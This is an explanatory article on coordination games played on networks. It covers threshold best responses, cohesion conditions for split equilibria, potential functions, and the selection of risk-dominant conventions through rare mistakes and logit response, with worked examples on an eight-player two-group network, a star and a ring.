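# Which equilibrium prevails when people coordinate with their neighbours on a network

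## The game, the best-response rule and the equilibria a graph allows

In a coordination game, each player does best by doing what the other does. Two firms gain if they store their files in the same format, and two friends gain if they join the same messaging service. Such games have several stable outcomes. If both firms use the same format, whether old or new, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

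In a large population, most people need to match only the people they deal with. A graph represents each player as a point, and an edge joins two players who interact, called neighbours. The theory of coordination on networks is about what such a population ends up doing. Everyone may settle on the same one of two actions, or the population may divide, with one action in some parts of the graph and the other elsewhere. Game theorists have studied the question since the early 1990s to understand technical standards, social norms and the spread of innovations. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gave the model a general form that does not depend on a particular network shape.

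### Stag or hare

The usual example comes from a story in Rousseau's discourse on inequality. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

| Payoff to a hunter who chooses | if the other hunts stag | if the other hunts hare |
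|---|---|---|
| stag | 4 | 0 |
| hare | 3 | 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare gets 3 instead of 4, and one who switches alone from hare to stag gets 0 instead of 3.

How likely must it be that the other hunts hare before hare becomes the better choice? If that probability is p, stag earns 4(1 − p) on average and hare earns 3. Hare is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 1/4. Call hare action 1 and stag action 0. The number 1/4 is then the threshold q of action 1. Morris gives a general formula for q. Write u(a, b) for the payoff to a player who chooses a against b. A player who leaves a match on action 0 loses L₀ = u(0,0) − u(1,0), and one who leaves a match on action 1 loses L₁ = u(1,1) − u(0,1). The threshold is the first loss as a share of the two together:

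q = L₀ / (L₀ + L₁)

A player who leaves a joint stag hunt loses 4 − 3 = 1, and a player who leaves joint hare hunting loses 3 − 0 = 3, so q = 1/(1 + 3).

In their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in two ways, which favour different equilibria in the stag hunt. Joint stag hunting is payoff-dominant because it gives both players more than joint hare hunting. Hare is risk-dominant because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance using the product of the two players' losses from deviating, which is 3 × 3 = 9 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is equivalent to checking whether q is below 1/2.

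Harsanyi and Selten's theory had to select one solution for every game, and they ranked payoff dominance first because they thought rational players could count on each other to see their common interest. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, objected that this reasoning comes close to assuming its conclusion. They imagine a bet that wins you $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if that person declines. Joint acceptance is payoff-dominant, but the bet is worth taking only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept, and they expect many people to hesitate even after talking it over. Harsanyi changed his mind and in 1995 adopted risk dominance as the deciding criterion.

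### From two players to a graph

On a network, each player has several neighbours, plays the game with each of them and adds up the payoffs. A player must use the same action with every neighbour. Otherwise, a player could hunt stag with one neighbour and hare with another, and the network would be just a collection of separate two-person games. The condition fits choices that are costly or odd to vary from partner to partner, such as which computer system to use or whether to use American or British spelling in academic writing. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) gives the spelling choice as an example of a harmless convention.

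Take a player with d neighbours, k of whom play action 1. Switching from 0 to 1 gains u(1,1) − u(0,1) on each of those k edges and loses u(0,0) − u(1,0) on each of the other d − k. Action 1 is therefore a best response when

k [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] ≥ (d − k) [u(0,0) − u(1,0)],

and collecting the terms in k turns this into k/d ≥ q. The share of neighbours on action 1 has taken the place of the probability p, and the threshold is the same number. A hunter with three neighbours, one of whom hunts hare, earns 8 from stag and 9 from hare, so a single hare hunter among three neighbours is enough to win that player over.

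In best-response dynamics, players keep revising their choices by this rule. Each player chooses what is best against the neighbours' current actions, without forecasting how the neighbours will respond, which is why Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, call the rule myopic. A player is indifferent when exactly a share q of the neighbours play 1, so a model needs a convention for breaking ties. Ties can arise only if q times the number of neighbours is a whole number, so for most values of q the convention has no effect.

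The rule depends on payoffs only through q, so Morris replaces them with the simplest payoffs that have the same q. A player gets q for each neighbour matched on action 0, 1 − q for each neighbour matched on action 1, and nothing for a mismatch. In the stag hunt, subtracting 3 from both payoffs a hunter can get when the other hunts stag leaves 1 for stag and 0 for hare. Dividing all the payoffs by 4 then gives 1/4 for matching on stag and 3/4 for matching on hare. Neither step affects any decision, because a hunter cannot choose what the other does and compares only the payoffs available against that choice.

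The normalised payoffs don't show which convention is better for the players. In the original game everyone prefers the stag convention, which pays 4 against 3 for hare, but in the normalised game the hare convention pays three times as much as stag. Under Morris's payoffs the risk-dominant convention always appears to pay more. Normalising doesn't change what players will do, and it doesn't change which convention is risk-dominant, because risk dominance depends only on best responses. Harsanyi and Selten made that one of the axioms from which they derived risk dominance.

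The same caution applies to models that set the payoff of a mismatch to zero. Easley and Kleinberg give players a for matching on a new technology and b for matching on an old one, so q = b/(a + b). The new technology is then better for everyone exactly when it is risk-dominant, so a finding that "the better technology spreads" is really a finding that the risk-dominant action spreads, which in the stag hunt is hare.

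### Which divisions can last

The set X of players who use action 1 fully describes the state of the network. To determine when X is an equilibrium, Morris measures how inward-looking a group is. A group is p-cohesive if each member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside the group. The member with the smallest share determines the group's cohesion, so a village in which one family has half its ties outside is only 1/2-cohesive, however closed the other families are.

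The set X is an equilibrium exactly when X is q-cohesive and the set of all remaining players is (1 − q)-cohesive. This follows from applying the threshold rule to every player. Players in X have no reason to switch if at least a share q of their neighbours are in X, and players outside have none if at least a share 1 − q of their neighbours are outside. Both conventions are always equilibria, because under a convention all neighbours choose the same action.

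Whether an equilibrium can include both actions depends on the graph. Suppose all n players are neighbours of one another, and m of them, some but not all, use action 1. A player using action 1 has m − 1 neighbours who also use it, and action 1 is a best response only if m − 1 is at least q(n − 1). A player using action 0 has m neighbours who use action 1, and action 0 is a best response only if m is at most q(n − 1). These conditions cannot both hold, because m − 1 would then be at least m. An equilibrium with both actions can therefore exist, at any q, only if some pairs of players are not neighbours.

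Divisions are easy to sustain when enough edges are missing. Morris proved that a split equilibrium exists if and only if the network contains two non-overlapping groups, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive. The two groups need not cover the whole network. To see why two such groups are enough, suppose the q-cohesive group starts on action 1 and everyone else starts on action 0. Suppose also that the (1 − q)-cohesive group is held on action 0, while players in neither group move to action 1 whenever the best-response rule requires it. Once these moves stop, every player on action 1 has enough neighbours on action 1 to stay there, and the players in neither group who are still on action 0 have too few to switch. The (1 − q)-cohesive group would stay on action 0 even if it were not held there, because its own members supply the share 1 − q of neighbours that each of them requires.

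A network made up of m communities, each cohesive enough to sustain either action by itself, has at least 2 to the power m equilibria, because each community can settle on either action independently of the others. Ye and colleagues describe this pattern as local coordination with global diversity. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, let players differ in their thresholds and found that even on a ring of n players the number of equilibria can be as low as 2 or as high as 2 to the power n/3, which is more than a thousand for thirty players. They also proved that counting the equilibria of an arbitrary network is #P-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) compares coordination games with games in which players gain by differing from their neighbours, and finds that coordination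 games typically have fewer equilibria but take longer to reach one.

Split equilibria resemble communities, the densely connected groups that network scientists look for in graphs. *Nonlinear Nonlocal Diffusion Equations for the Analysis of Coordination* (2025) treats the game with equal payoffs on both actions as a local form of the search for communities, and *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (2026) develops the connection for graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges. The resemblance is closest at q = 1/2, where every player must have at least half of his or her neighbours in the same camp. It is weaker at q = 0.2, where a set of players can stay on action 1 even if four fifths of each member's ties lead outside the set, provided the outsiders are mostly tied to one another.

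### Whether revision comes to rest

Knowing the equilibria does not settle whether players who follow the rule will arrive at one. If they revise one at a time they must, and the proof uses a single number for the whole network, its potential:

Φ = (1 − q) × (edges with both ends on 1) + q × (edges with both ends on 0)

When a player with k of d neighbours on action 1 switches from 0 to 1, the player loses d − k matches on action 0, worth q each, and gains k matches on action 1, worth 1 − q each. The potential Φ changes by (1 − q)k − q(d − k) = k − qd, and the player's own normalised payoff changes by the same amount. Every switch that benefits the player who makes it therefore raises Φ. Since there are finitely many states, these switches must eventually end, at a state where no single switch raises Φ. That state is an equilibrium.

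The argument also bounds the number of switches. At q = 2/5 each improving switch adds at least 1/5 to Φ, and Φ cannot exceed 3/5 per edge, so a network with E edges reaches an equilibrium after at most 3E switches. The proof extends to the games in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018), where players have any number of actions and each edge has its own table of shared payoffs. Improving moves still lead to an equilibrium in these games.

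On any graph, the potential is highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant action, because every edge then contributes the larger of q and 1 − q, the most any edge can contribute. Payoff dominance does not raise a convention's potential. In the stag hunt, all-hare scores 3/4 per edge and all-stag, the payoff-dominant convention, scores 1/4. Ordinary best responses do not always reach the maximum, because they stop at the first state where no single player's switch would raise the potential.

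The guarantee no longer holds if everyone revises at the same moment. If two neighbours start on different actions and both respond at once, they swap actions and remain mismatched forever. Morris gives the same example for players on an infinite line, with odd-numbered players on one action and even-numbered players on the other. The potential argument fails because each player calculates the gain from switching as if the neighbours will stay put, but they may switch too.

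Adam and colleagues showed that on any finite network, from any starting point, simultaneous revision ends either at an equilibrium or in an alternation between two states, within a number of steps proportional to n². Part of their method is to double the network. They make two copies of each player, one for even-numbered periods and one for odd-numbered periods, and join the even copy of one player to the odd copy of another whenever the two are neighbours. Simultaneous revision on the original network then corresponds to the even and odd sides of the doubled network taking turns. Players on the same side are never neighbours, so it makes no difference whether they move together or one after another. The potential argument therefore applies again, and the doubled network eventually stops changing. If its two sides agree at that point, the original network has reached an equilibrium, and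 if they differ, it alternates between them.

### The highest and the lowest equilibrium

In a coordination game, action 1 also becomes more attractive to a player as more of their neighbours use it. The game therefore has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, ranked by which players use action 1. In the plain game, these are the two conventions, in which everyone uses the same action. This effect of neighbours is more useful to the analysis when some players never change their action, such as a firm whose contract ties it to the old format, or enthusiasts who use the new one whatever their neighbours do.

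The highest equilibrium can be found by starting every free player on action 1 and letting those who prefer action 0 switch to it. Each switch makes action 1 less attractive to the rest, so nobody who has switched wants to return, and the process stops after at most one switch per player. The players still on action 1 form the highest equilibrium, which means they include everyone who uses action 1 in any equilibrium. To see why, take all the players who use action 1 in some equilibrium. While they are all still on action 1, each has at least as many neighbours on action 1 as in that equilibrium, where action 1 was a best response, so none of them has a reason to switch.

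Starting from all-0 and letting players move up gives the lowest equilibrium by the same reasoning. From either extreme, players move in only one direction, so their choices cannot alternate even if they revise simultaneously. Easley and Kleinberg rely on this when they follow the spread of an innovation from a few committed adopters. A person who has switched never switches back, because the number of adopting neighbours only rises. Games with this property are called games with strategic complements, and *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* credits Topkis (1979) and Vives (1990) with early convergence results for them. If the highest and lowest equilibria coincide, there is only one equilibrium. If they differ, this argument does not settle what happens between them.

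### Two groups and a bridge

A network of eight players can illustrate all of this. The players form two groups of four, and within each group everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. A single edge, the bridge, connects one member of the first group to one member of the second. The two bridge players have four neighbours each, the other six have three, and the network has thirteen edges.

Let q = 0.4. An ordinary member needs 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 neighbours on action 1 and a bridge player needs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so everyone needs two. In equilibrium, each group must be unanimous. If only one member plays action 1, that member has at most one neighbour on action 1, across the bridge, and switches to action 0. If two or three members play action 1, every member on action 0 has at least two neighbours on action 1 and switches to it. This leaves four candidates: all on 1, all on 0, and the two states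 with one group on each action. All four are equilibria. In the split states, action 1 cannot spread across the bridge, because the bridge player on action 0 has only one neighbour in four on action 1, a share of 0.25, which is below q.

If q falls to 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.6 and 0.8 neighbours, so a player will choose action 1 if at least one neighbour uses it. Suppose the first group again starts on 1 and the second on 0. The second group's bridge player switches to 1 because the share of its neighbours on 1, 0.25, now exceeds q. The other three players in the group then each have one neighbour in three on 1, so they switch too. Only the two conventions remain as equilibria, because any player on 0 with a neighbour on 1 will switch.

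Cohesion gives the exact boundary. Each group is 3/4-cohesive, because its bridge player has three of four neighbours inside. A split needs one group to be q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive, so it survives when q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The potential shows the same change as a landscape. The first group is on action 1 throughout, and members of the second group go over one by one:

| Second-group members on action 1 | Φ at q = 0.4 | Φ at q = 0.2 |
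|---|---|---|
| none | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| the bridge player | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| the bridge player and one other | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| the bridge player and two others | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| all four | 7.8 | 10.4 |

At q = 0.2, each switch raises the potential, so best responses lead everyone in the second group to switch. At q = 0.4, the first two switches would lower the potential, so nobody following the best-response rule makes them, even though the potential would end up higher than it started if the whole group switched.

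Players can be worse off at a higher potential. With stag still at 4, raising the safe payoff of hare from 3 to 3.2 makes hare's threshold exactly 0.2. If the first group hunts hare, the second group's bridge player earns 12 from stag (three partners at 4, one at 0) and 12.8 from hare, so she switches to hare. The other three follow, and their payoffs fall from 12 to 9.6 each. Every player chose a best response, but the group's total fell from 48 to 41.6.

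The same pattern appears in less regular networks. Easley and Kleinberg follow a new technology through a network of seventeen people with a threshold of q = 2/5. It starts with two adopters, reaches seven people in three steps and then stops at the edges of tightly connected parts of the network. When they raise the payoff from matching on the new technology from 3 to 4, the threshold drops to 1/3, the spread resumes and everyone adopts.

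At q = 0.4 the eight players have four equilibria, and the best-response rule gives no reason to expect one over another unless we know where the players started. Once they reach an equilibrium, the rule keeps them there, but mistakes can move them. Suppose two members of the second group, one of them the bridge player, try action 1 by mistake. If one of the other two members revises next, that member sees two of three neighbours on action 1 and joins them, and the whole group switches. If the non-bridge member who made the mistake revises first, that member switches back and the bridge player soon follows. A theory of selection therefore has to predict which equilibria a population reaches, from which starting points, and whether it reaches them within a human lifetime.

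## Rare mistakes as a way of selecting a convention (from 1993)

If players always choose best responses, a population stays at the first equilibrium it reaches. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed studying such populations under small random shocks that never stop. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob applied the idea to coordination games, as did Young in *The Evolution of Conventions*. Players in these models usually choose a best response, but make a mistake with a small probability ε. The mistake may be a slip, an experiment, or the choice of a newcomer who doesn't know what the others have been doing.

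With mistakes, a population can get from any state to any other, so its starting point doesn't matter in the long run. For each mistake probability ε, a single long-run distribution gives the share of time the population spends in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as ε goes to zero.

### Forty mistakes against sixty

In a group of 100 players who are all neighbours of one another, with q = 0.4, players revise one at a time in random order, and each revision picks the wrong action with probability ε. Each player has 99 neighbours, so action 1 is a best response when at least 40 of them use it.

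Suppose everyone starts on action 0. If 39 players switch by mistake, the other 61 still prefer action 0, and the 39 switch back when they next revise. After a fortieth mistake, each player still on action 0 sees 40 neighbours on action 1 and wants to switch too. Each switch makes action 1 more attractive to the rest, so the population can reach all-1 without any more mistakes. Going from all-1 back to all-0 takes 60 mistakes, because players on action 1 want to leave only when they see at most 39 others on it.

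Leaving all-0 takes 40 mistakes close together, which has a probability of order ε⁴⁰, while leaving all-1 takes 60, which has a probability of order ε⁶⁰. Over a long period the population moves from all-0 to all-1 as often as it moves back, give or take one move, so it must spend more time in all-1 by a factor of order ε⁴⁰/ε⁶⁰, or 1/ε²⁰. This factor grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so the long-run share of time spent in all-1 approaches one.

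The exact ratio is not much harder to find. In the long run, the number of players on action 1 rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. In each of the first 40 steps up from all-0, the rise needs a mistake and the fall does not, which contributes a factor of ε/(1 − ε). Each of the other 60 steps contributes the inverse. The numbers of players available to make each move cancel between the two ends, leaving

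(share of time at all-1) / (share of time at all-0) = ((1 − ε)/ε)²⁰.

With one mistake in ten choices the ratio is about 10¹⁹, and with one in a hundred it is about 10⁴⁰.

*Population Games* (Blume 1995) plots the whole distribution for a population of this size and threshold. In this version, a player who errs picks an action at random, with action 0 more likely. When players err in 17 per cent of their choices, the distribution has two peaks of about equal height, one near each convention. At 10 per cent, the upper peak, at 93 players on action 1, is 20,000 times as likely as the lower one, at 2 players. At 1 per cent, the peaks are at 100 and 0, and the probability of 0 is negligible. The bias towards action 0 helps all-0 while mistakes are common, but all-1 still wins in the limit as mistakes become rare, because a fixed bias multiplies the odds by a constant and 1/ε²⁰ eventually outgrows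 any constant. All-0 would win only if mistaken players never chose action 1.

Players know less in Young's model, where each draws an incomplete sample of others' recent choices and plays a best response to it. Suppose a sample holds twelve past choices and q is again 0.4. Five mistakes in the recent record can be enough to move the population from all-0 to all-1, because several players in a row may happen to draw all five. Moving back takes eight mistakes. These counts depend on sample size, not population size, but it still takes fewer mistakes to reach all-1 than to leave it.

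In both models the selected convention is the risk-dominant one, because with q below 1/2 the move to all-1 takes fewer mistakes than the move back. In the stag hunt, where hare has a threshold of 1/4, a mixed population of 100 needs 25 mistakes to go from stag to hare and 75 to go from hare to stag. The population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag.

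The result describes the share of time the population spends at each convention. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, stresses that with even a little noise, play never settles down, and a large majority will return to the other action infinitely often. The result also requires mistakes to continue, because if they die out quickly enough, the population can remain at whichever convention it last reached. Over any fixed stretch of time, a large mixed population moves towards the convention on its own side of the 40 per cent mark. The wait for 40 mistakes at once can be so long that Glenn Ellison turned to players who deal only with near neighbours.

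### Least-cost trees, radius and coradius

Comparing the number of mistakes needed to move from each equilibrium to the other is enough when there are only two. If there are more, a population may move between conventions through split equilibria, so every route has to be considered. The general method comes from work by the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell on randomly disturbed systems. The two groups of four joined by a bridge have four equilibria at q = 0.4 and are small enough to show how the method works.

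The first step is to find the smallest number of mistakes that can take the network from each equilibrium to each neighbouring one.

| Move | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|
| all-0 to one group on action 1 | 2 |
| one group on action 1 to all-1 | 1 |
| all-1 to one group on action 1 | 2 |
| one group on action 1 to all-0 | 2 |

A single mistake is enough in the second row because of the bridge. Suppose the first group is on action 1 and an ordinary member of the second group tries it by mistake. The second group's bridge player now has two of four neighbours on action 1, one in each group, and switches. The remaining two members then each see two of three neighbours on action 1 and switch as well. A single mistake does not spread action 0 in this way. If, from the same starting point, an ordinary member of the first group switches to 0 by mistake, that group's bridge player still has two of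 four neighbours on action 1, more than the required 40 per cent, and does not switch.

The second step is to draw trees for each equilibrium, with that equilibrium as the root. In each tree, every other equilibrium has one arrow leaving it, and following the arrows from anywhere leads to the root. An equilibrium's long-run share is proportional to the combined probability of all its trees. As ε goes to zero, the trees with the fewest total mistakes along their arrows dominate, so the stochastically stable equilibria are the roots of those trees.

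The tree for all-1 that needs the fewest mistakes takes 4, with an arrow from all-0 to one of the split equilibria (2 mistakes) and an arrow from each split equilibrium to all-1 (1 each). The minimum for all-0 is 5, with arrows from one split equilibrium to all-1 (1 mistake), from all-1 to the other split equilibrium (2), and from there to all-0 (2). The minimum for each split equilibrium is also 5, so only all-1 is stochastically stable. In the mixed population of 100, each tree is a single arrow, which takes 40 mistakes for all-1 and 60 for all-0.

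Drawing trees takes a lot of work when a network has thousands of equilibria. Ellison published a quicker test in 2000, and *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) uses it to derive many of the field's main results. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of that equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of states from which best responses are sure to lead back to it. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, that equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one. The population then stays there for a time of order (1/ε) to the power of the radius, and returns from anywhere else much faster.

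In the mixed population, all-1 has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40, so it passes the radius-coradius test. In the network of two groups, all-1 has a radius of 2, but moving there from all-0 takes 2 + 1 = 3 mistakes, so its coradius is 3 and the test is inconclusive. Ellison also defined a modified coradius, which Opolot states formally in *On the relationship between p-dominance and stochastic stability in network games*. It subtracts the radius of each equilibrium along the route, because a population can rest at such an equilibrium until the next mistake, so the mistakes need not all happen at once. A split equilibrium here has a radius of 1, which lowers the coradius of all-1 from 3 to 2. This only equals the radius, so the modified test is also inconclusive, and the tree count is needed to show that all-1 prevails.

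### When costly mistakes are rarer

Kandori, Mailath and Rob made all mistakes equally likely, however much they cost the player. Lawrence Blume's 1993 article on the statistical mechanics of strategic interaction used logit response instead. A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the payoff from that action). With the normalised payoffs, a player with k of d neighbours on action 1 chooses it with probability

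1 / (1 + exp(−β(k − qd))).

At β = 0 the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows the choice approaches a best response. With β = 5 and q = 0.4, a player with three neighbours chooses action 1 about once in 400 revisions if none of them uses it. If one neighbour uses it, action 1 is still the worse choice, but by a much smaller margin, and the player chooses it in more than a quarter of revisions.

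On any graph, this rule has a long-run distribution that can be written down in one line. The share of time spent in state x is proportional to exp(βΦ(x)), where Φ is the potential. To see why, take two states x and y that differ only in one player's action. Suppose that player gets u₀ from the action in x and u₁ from the action in y. When the player revises, the neighbours are the same in both states, and Φ changes by the player's own gain, so

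(probability of moving from x to y) / (probability of moving from y to x) = exp(β(u₁ − u₀)) = exp(β(Φ(y) − Φ(x))).

So if the shares of time the population spends in each state are proportional to exp(βΦ), it moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. This holds for every such pair, so revision leaves the distribution unchanged. The long-run distribution is unique because logit players can move the population from any state to any other.

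As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the states with the highest potential. When q is below 1/2, all-1 has the highest potential on any graph, because every edge contributes its maximum, 1 − q. If every player has a neighbour, any other state gives less on at least one edge, so all-1, the risk-dominant convention, is the only stochastically stable state under logit response. With E edges, the odds of all-1 against all-0 are exp(β(1 − 2q)E).

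In the network of two groups with thirteen edges, Φ is 7.8 at all-1, 6.0 at each split equilibrium and 5.2 at all-0. At β = 5 the network spends about 8,000 times as long at all-1 as at either split equilibrium, and about 55 times as long at each split equilibrium as at all-0. When the network is away from all-1, it is therefore more likely to be divided between the two actions than united on action 0.

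Physicists had long used the same distribution in the Ising model of magnetism, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Montanari and Saberi (2018) write the coordination game as an Ising model in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*. The advantage of the risk-dominant action then acts like an outside magnetic field on each player, with strength 1 − 2q per neighbour.

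The selected convention is independent of the graph's shape only because players want to match their neighbours. Blume points out in *Population Games* that a game in which players gain by differing from their neighbours also has a potential, but the states that maximise it depend on the graph.

### Equally likely mistakes on any network

Peski (2010), in *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics*, proved that if all mistakes are equally likely, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on every network. Under a further condition, it is the only stochastically stable convention.

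The first result rests on a property called asymmetry, which *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) states simply for two actions. Suppose x and y are any two states such that everyone who plays 0 in x plays 1 in y. Asymmetry towards action 1 means that a player's switch to 0 in x is never easier than the same player's switch to 1 in y. Best responses have this property whenever q is at most 1/2. If action 0 is a best response for a player in x, at least a share 1 − q of that player's neighbours play 0. All these neighbours play 1 in y, and 1 − q is at least q, so action 1 is a best response for the player in y.

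Because of this property, moving from all-0 to all-1 never takes more mistakes than moving from all-1 to all-0. Suppose one copy of the network follows any route from all-1 to all-0, while a second copy starts at all-0. Each time a player in the first copy moves to action 0, the same player in the second copy moves to action 1, if not already there, and stays there. A move in the second copy needs a mistake only if the matching move in the first copy did. By the time the first copy has reached all-0, the second has reached all-1. Peski's theorem extends the conclusion to networks with any number of other equilibria.

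Newton showed that if every player's rule is asymmetric, so is the whole process, whether players revise together or separately. All-1 is therefore still stochastically stable when some players follow best responses with equally likely mistakes and others use logit response. Nax and Newton (2022) extended the selection of risk-dominant actions to players who think further ahead about how others will choose.

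None of this rules out a tie in which all-0 is stochastically stable too. Peski's condition for excluding a tie, as Opolot restates it, is

q ≤ ½(1 − 1/d),

where d is the smallest odd number of neighbours that any player has. The formula has a simple meaning. A player with an odd number d of neighbours can never see exactly half of them on action 1. The largest share below one half is (d − 1)/2 out of d, which is the right-hand side of the condition. So the condition requires that a player still choose action 1 when just under half of the neighbours use it. The limit is 1/3 for d = 3, 2/5 for d = 5 and 3/7 for d = 7.

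The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the network of two groups joined by a bridge, ordinary members have three neighbours each, so the condition holds only up to q = 1/3, but the tree count selected only all-1 at q = 0.4. If any player has just one neighbour, the limit falls to zero and the condition never holds.

A star network shows that the gap can occur. The player at the centre has twelve neighbours, called leaves, and each leaf's only neighbour is the centre. Let q be 0.4 again. A leaf always wants to copy the centre, so the two conventions are the only equilibria. The centre prefers action 1 if at least five leaves use it.

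Suppose all thirteen players are on action 0 and the centre switches to action 1 by mistake. Every leaf now wants to follow. If five leaves revise before the centre does, the centre will want to stay on action 1, and the remaining leaves will switch too. One mistake by the centre can also move the network from all-1 back to all-0, but eight leaves must follow it before it revises. Since one mistake is enough in either direction, both conventions are stochastically stable.

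The order of revision determines how much time the star spends at each of the two conventions. The centre is equally likely to take any of the thirteen places in the order, so it comes after the first five players with probability 8/13 and after the first eight with probability 5/13. The centre errs equally often under either convention, so as ε goes to zero, the star spends 8/13 of its time (about 62 per cent) at all-1 and 5/13 at all-0. Risk dominance gives action 1 the larger share but does not eliminate action 0.

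The result on the same star is different under logit response. With twelve edges, all-1 has a potential of 7.2 and all-0 has a potential of 4.8, so the odds in favour of all-1 are exp(2.4β), which is about 160,000 at β = 5 and grows without limit as β increases. Under all-0, a centre that switched by mistake would lose twelve matches worth 0.4 each, or 4.8 in total, so logit players hardly ever make that mistake. Change is more likely to begin with mistakes by five leaves, which lose 0.4 each, or 2 in total.

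### Where the error rates come from

On the star, whether one convention survives or two depends on the assumption about mistakes. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed more generally in 1996 that if error rates may differ from state to state, a suitable choice of rates can select any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player would lose by switching alone.

In the mixed population of 100, suppose players err with probability ε when action 1 is their best response, but only with probability ε² when action 0 is. Leaving all-0 still takes 40 mistakes, but their joint probability is now of order ε⁸⁰. Leaving all-1 takes 60 mistakes, with a joint probability of order ε⁶⁰. As both error rates go to zero, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at all-0, even though action 1 is still risk-dominant. Such a difference in error rates could hold if all-0 is the payoff-dominant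 convention, since people may experiment less when they are doing well.

In Bergin and Lipman's construction, one kind of mistake becomes infinitely rarer than the other as ε goes to zero, whereas in Blume's example mistaken players chose action 0 more often by a fixed factor. The construction also violates Peski's asymmetry condition, since a mistaken switch to action 1 is now harder than the mirrored switch to action 0. The objection therefore still applies to Peski's theorem. The theorem identifies what has to be true of people's mistakes for risk dominance to decide the outcome, but whether their mistakes are like that is a question about behaviour.

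Game theorists have replied that a model should derive error rates from people's reasons for departing from a best response, rather than let the rates take any value. *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks* (Opolot, 2016) distinguishes mistakes that come from trying out actions from mistakes that come from random shocks to payoffs. Logit response models the second kind. A player adds a random amount to the payoff of each action and picks the action with the larger total, so once β is fixed, the payoffs determine how rare each mistake is.

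Deriving error rates from a model of behaviour limits the choice of rates, but it need not favour risk dominance. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) studied conventions between an elite and a subordinate class in which people reject the existing convention partly on purpose. They found that an unequal, inefficient and risk-dominated convention can be stochastically stable if deviations are intentional enough and the subordinate class is large enough relative to the elite. The difference in class size helps to explain this, because restoring an unequal convention takes refusals by a share of the small elite, which is far fewer people than the share of the large subordinate class needed to overturn it. The model in *Muddling Through* ties noise to how players learn and to evolutionary pressure, and selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium under some conditions and the risk-dominant one under others.

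Another reply depends on the structure of the network. In the mixed population, the number of mistakes needed to move from either convention to the other grows with the population, so changing the error rates can reverse the comparison. Suppose instead that three mistakes are always enough for best responses to lead everyone to action 1, while the number needed to return grows with the network. If mistakes towards action 1 are made as rare as ε², those three are as unlikely as six mistakes of probability ε, but in a large enough network the return takes more than six. Weidenholzer reports an argument of this kind by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi. Opolot's 2016 result for growing networks also allows error rates to vary from state to state, provided they do not depend on the size of the population. Both arguments require an action that can spread from a small group by best responses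 alone.

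## Local interaction on rings and grids (1993–2000)

If a convention takes billions of years to prevail, its eventual success is a poor guide to what people do now. Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised this problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, an example Weidenholzer retells. Many people regard the keyboard as inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching separately are very unlikely to displace it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, made the speed of change the central issue. He argued that what a large mixed population does depends largely on history, whereas mistakes and best responses may determine the outcome when people interact with only a few neighbours.

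In a mixed population, the expected time from all-0 until action 1 is everyone's best response can be calculated exactly. The table gives this time for q = 0.4, when players revise one at a time in random order and one choice in ten is a mistake. Each player revises once per unit of time on average.

| Players | Mistakes needed | Expected revisions per player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 50 |
| 20 | 8 | 760 |
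| 50 | 20 | 5 million |
| 100 | 40 | 20 trillion |

If everyone revised their choice once a day, a group of ten would change convention in under two months, a group of twenty in about two years, and a group of fifty in about 14,000 years. The wait grows exponentially with group size because the number of people who must make a mistake at the same time is a fixed share of the group.

### The ring

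Ellison placed the players around a circle and let each interact only with the nearest players on either side. In the simplest case, each player has two neighbours. If q is below 1/2, action 1 is then a best response whenever at least one neighbour plays it, because one neighbour is half of the neighbourhood.

Suppose everyone is on action 0 and player 10 switches to action 1 by mistake. Players 9 and 11 now each have one neighbour on action 1 and prefer to switch. If player 9 revises next, players 9 and 10 each have a neighbour on action 1, so neither wants to switch back. Players 8 and 11 then want to switch, followed by 7 and 12, and action 1 spreads around the ring in both directions through best responses. The spread fails only if player 10 revises before either neighbour does, sees both of them on action 0 and switches back. Each of the three is equally likely to revise first, so a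 lone mistake starts a spread with probability 2/3.

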